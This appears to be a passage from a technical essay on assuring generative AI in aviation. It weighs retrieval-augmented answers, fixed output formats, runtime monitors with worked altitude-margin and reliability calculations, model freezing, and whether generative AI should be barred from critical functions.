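Iyengar and colleagues also state that language models specially trained for a technical field hallucinate in 15% to 25% of their answers to technical questions. They took this range from an earlier publication and mention it only in passing, without naming the models or giving the number of questions. The range may be accurate for some test, but it should not serve as an error rate for aviation. As the reviews of clinical notes showed, the same outputs can have a very low or very high error rate depending on how strictly someone judges them.

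### Answers from retrieved documents

Iyengar and colleagues' system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and a model writes an answer based on them. This is probably the most useful safeguard for answering questions about manuals and regulations. It can supply documents newer than the model's training, such as a recent airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type), and can show the user where the answer comes from.

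Errors can enter at either step. If the search finds the right passage for 97 of 100 questions, and the model reports the passage correctly 98% of the time, the share of right answers is

0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95.

The other five answers may also come with a citation. In maintenance, the most dangerous case could be a citation to a genuine passage about a different version of the aircraft. A mechanic who opens the cited page will find the same number there, and must notice the heading to realize that it does not apply. The retrieved document may also be out of date or wrong.

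The display could reduce this risk by placing the original passage and its heading next to the answer, or by showing only the passage, so that the model cannot misreport it. For a single torque value or speed limit, a good search function may be all a mechanic needs.

### Fixed output formats

A developer can also restrict what the model can write. Before each token, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and draws from the rest. A cockpit assistant could then produce only a known type of instruction followed by a permitted value, such as an altitude in whole thousands of feet. This would prevent it from adding invented sentences like those Whisper produced.

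The restriction guarantees the form of the output but not its accuracy. Both 10,000 and 11,000 feet are permitted altitudes, so the assistant can still confuse them. The format might even make matters worse by forcing the assistant to choose when the radio message was unintelligible. Designers should therefore include "unclear" among the permitted outputs. This helps only if the model chooses "unclear" when it should, and language models often guess when they should decline to answer.

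Fixed formats are most useful when another program has to read the output. A flight-planning computer can reject an unknown waypoint or an impossible date before anyone relies on it. The errors that remain all look plausible, so whoever checks the output should not take a valid format as evidence that the content is right.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, verified component that checks a complex system while it runs. If the complex system is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a fallback, such as a conventional autopilot that climbs to a safe altitude. Engineers then do not need to know why the complex system made the error. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods that EASA might accept as evidence of compliance.

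Consider an invented system in which a generative model plans descents and must not take the aircraft below 1,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft descends at 25 feet per second. The monitor checks once a second, the fallback needs four seconds to respond, and the aircraft loses another 200 feet before it levels off. The monitor has to intervene at

1,000 + 25 × (1 + 4) + 200 = 1,325 feet.

A larger margin would be safer but would also interrupt more normal descents.

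The monitor's own reliability can be calculated in the same way. If the model proposes an unsafe descent once in 1,000 flight hours and the limit is one catastrophe in a billion, the monitor and fallback together may fail in at most one unsafe descent in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This requirement is demanding but realistic for a short program that compares a few measurements. Engineers can develop the program to level A, and by the rule of three they could support the claim with three million simulated descents without a failure. They would also need to show that the monitor and the model do not share a cause of failure. If both relied on an altimeter that wrongly showed a safe altitude, the monitor would not detect that the aircraft was too low.

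Such a monitor needs a limit on something it can measure, such as height, speed or bank angle, and it cannot measure the meaning of a sentence. A program could warn the crew if another aircraft is already at the altitude the assistant displays, but if that altitude is currently empty, the program could not detect that the controller said something else. A second language model could transcribe the same message, but it would not be a simple, verified component, and it might get the same words wrong.

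For level 3 systems, mefby describes a proposal for an "operational oversight system" that would replace a watchful person. A conventional program can do this job if it only involves keeping measurable quantities within bounds, but an overseer that has to understand a situation might need the same kind of AI that it is meant to control.

### Freezing the model

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The agency's first approvals are for learned AI. EASA likewise wants a fixed version of the model and an analysis of any change to the hardware or software that runs it, so that the test results remain valid.

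Freezing a model also preserves its errors. If the model misreads an abbreviation, it will do so on every aircraft with that version until the manufacturer tests and installs a correction. This is acceptable if the fault is known and has a published workaround, but much less so if nobody has discovered it.

Even a model that is no longer updated can give varying answers to the same input because of rounding differences on shared servers. An aircraft manufacturer could avoid this variation by running the model on a dedicated onboard computer and fixing the order of the calculations. It would probably have to use a smaller model, because computing power on an aircraft is limited.

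Freezing the model also conflicts with retrieval, because the system receives new inputs when the airline replaces pages in its manuals, even if the model stays the same. An organisation would need to test whether the revised documents lead to new errors, for example because two similar procedures now have nearly the same title.

### Prohibition or assurance

The engineer and former US Navy pilot Missy Cummings would bar generative AI from controlling weapons until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations. A panel of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics instead regards misleading output as a system-level problem that requirements and assurance can address.

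Engineers can't predict on which flight a hydraulic pump will fail, but they know roughly how often pumps fail and what happens when they do, so they can add a second pump. Cummings's condition can't require them to foresee each error, because they don't meet that standard for anything else. Her condition is reasonable even if it requires them only to know roughly how often errors occur and what they lead to, because testing can't establish either with enough confidence for a generative model in a critical task.

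It is stricter than necessary where a monitor can contain the consequences. The descent monitor in the example works no matter what the model hallucinates. Similarly, a simple program could stop a weapon from firing outside a permitted area, but it could not determine whether a vehicle inside the area is an ambulance. If a simple, verified program could reliably make that distinction, the military would not need a generative model to do it. So none of the four safeguards resolves Cummings's objection when it comes to choosing targets.

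The panel's view works best for tasks such as searching a manual. A requirement that every answer appear beside the original passage is easy to write and test, and it gives the mechanic a real chance of catching an error. Requirements help less when nobody can verify that the system meets them. "The displayed altitude shall match the controller's instruction" is clear, but a manufacturer would need an enormous number of correctly labelled radio messages to show that the assistant meets it often enough.

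Engineers can still solve that problem by looking at the whole system, though perhaps by removing the model. Controllers already send some instructions as digital text. If the altitude arrives that way, the cockpit can display it directly, and no program has to infer whether the controller said ten or eleven thousand feet.

EASA and the FAA follow the panel's approach in principle, accepting that manufacturers can assure machine learning with the right evidence. In practice, their policies for the most critical functions are closer to Cummings's position. EASA does not yet accept even conventional machine learning at levels A and B, and the manufacturer of a system that uses a language model would have to provide the same evidence with far less control over the model's training data and inputs.
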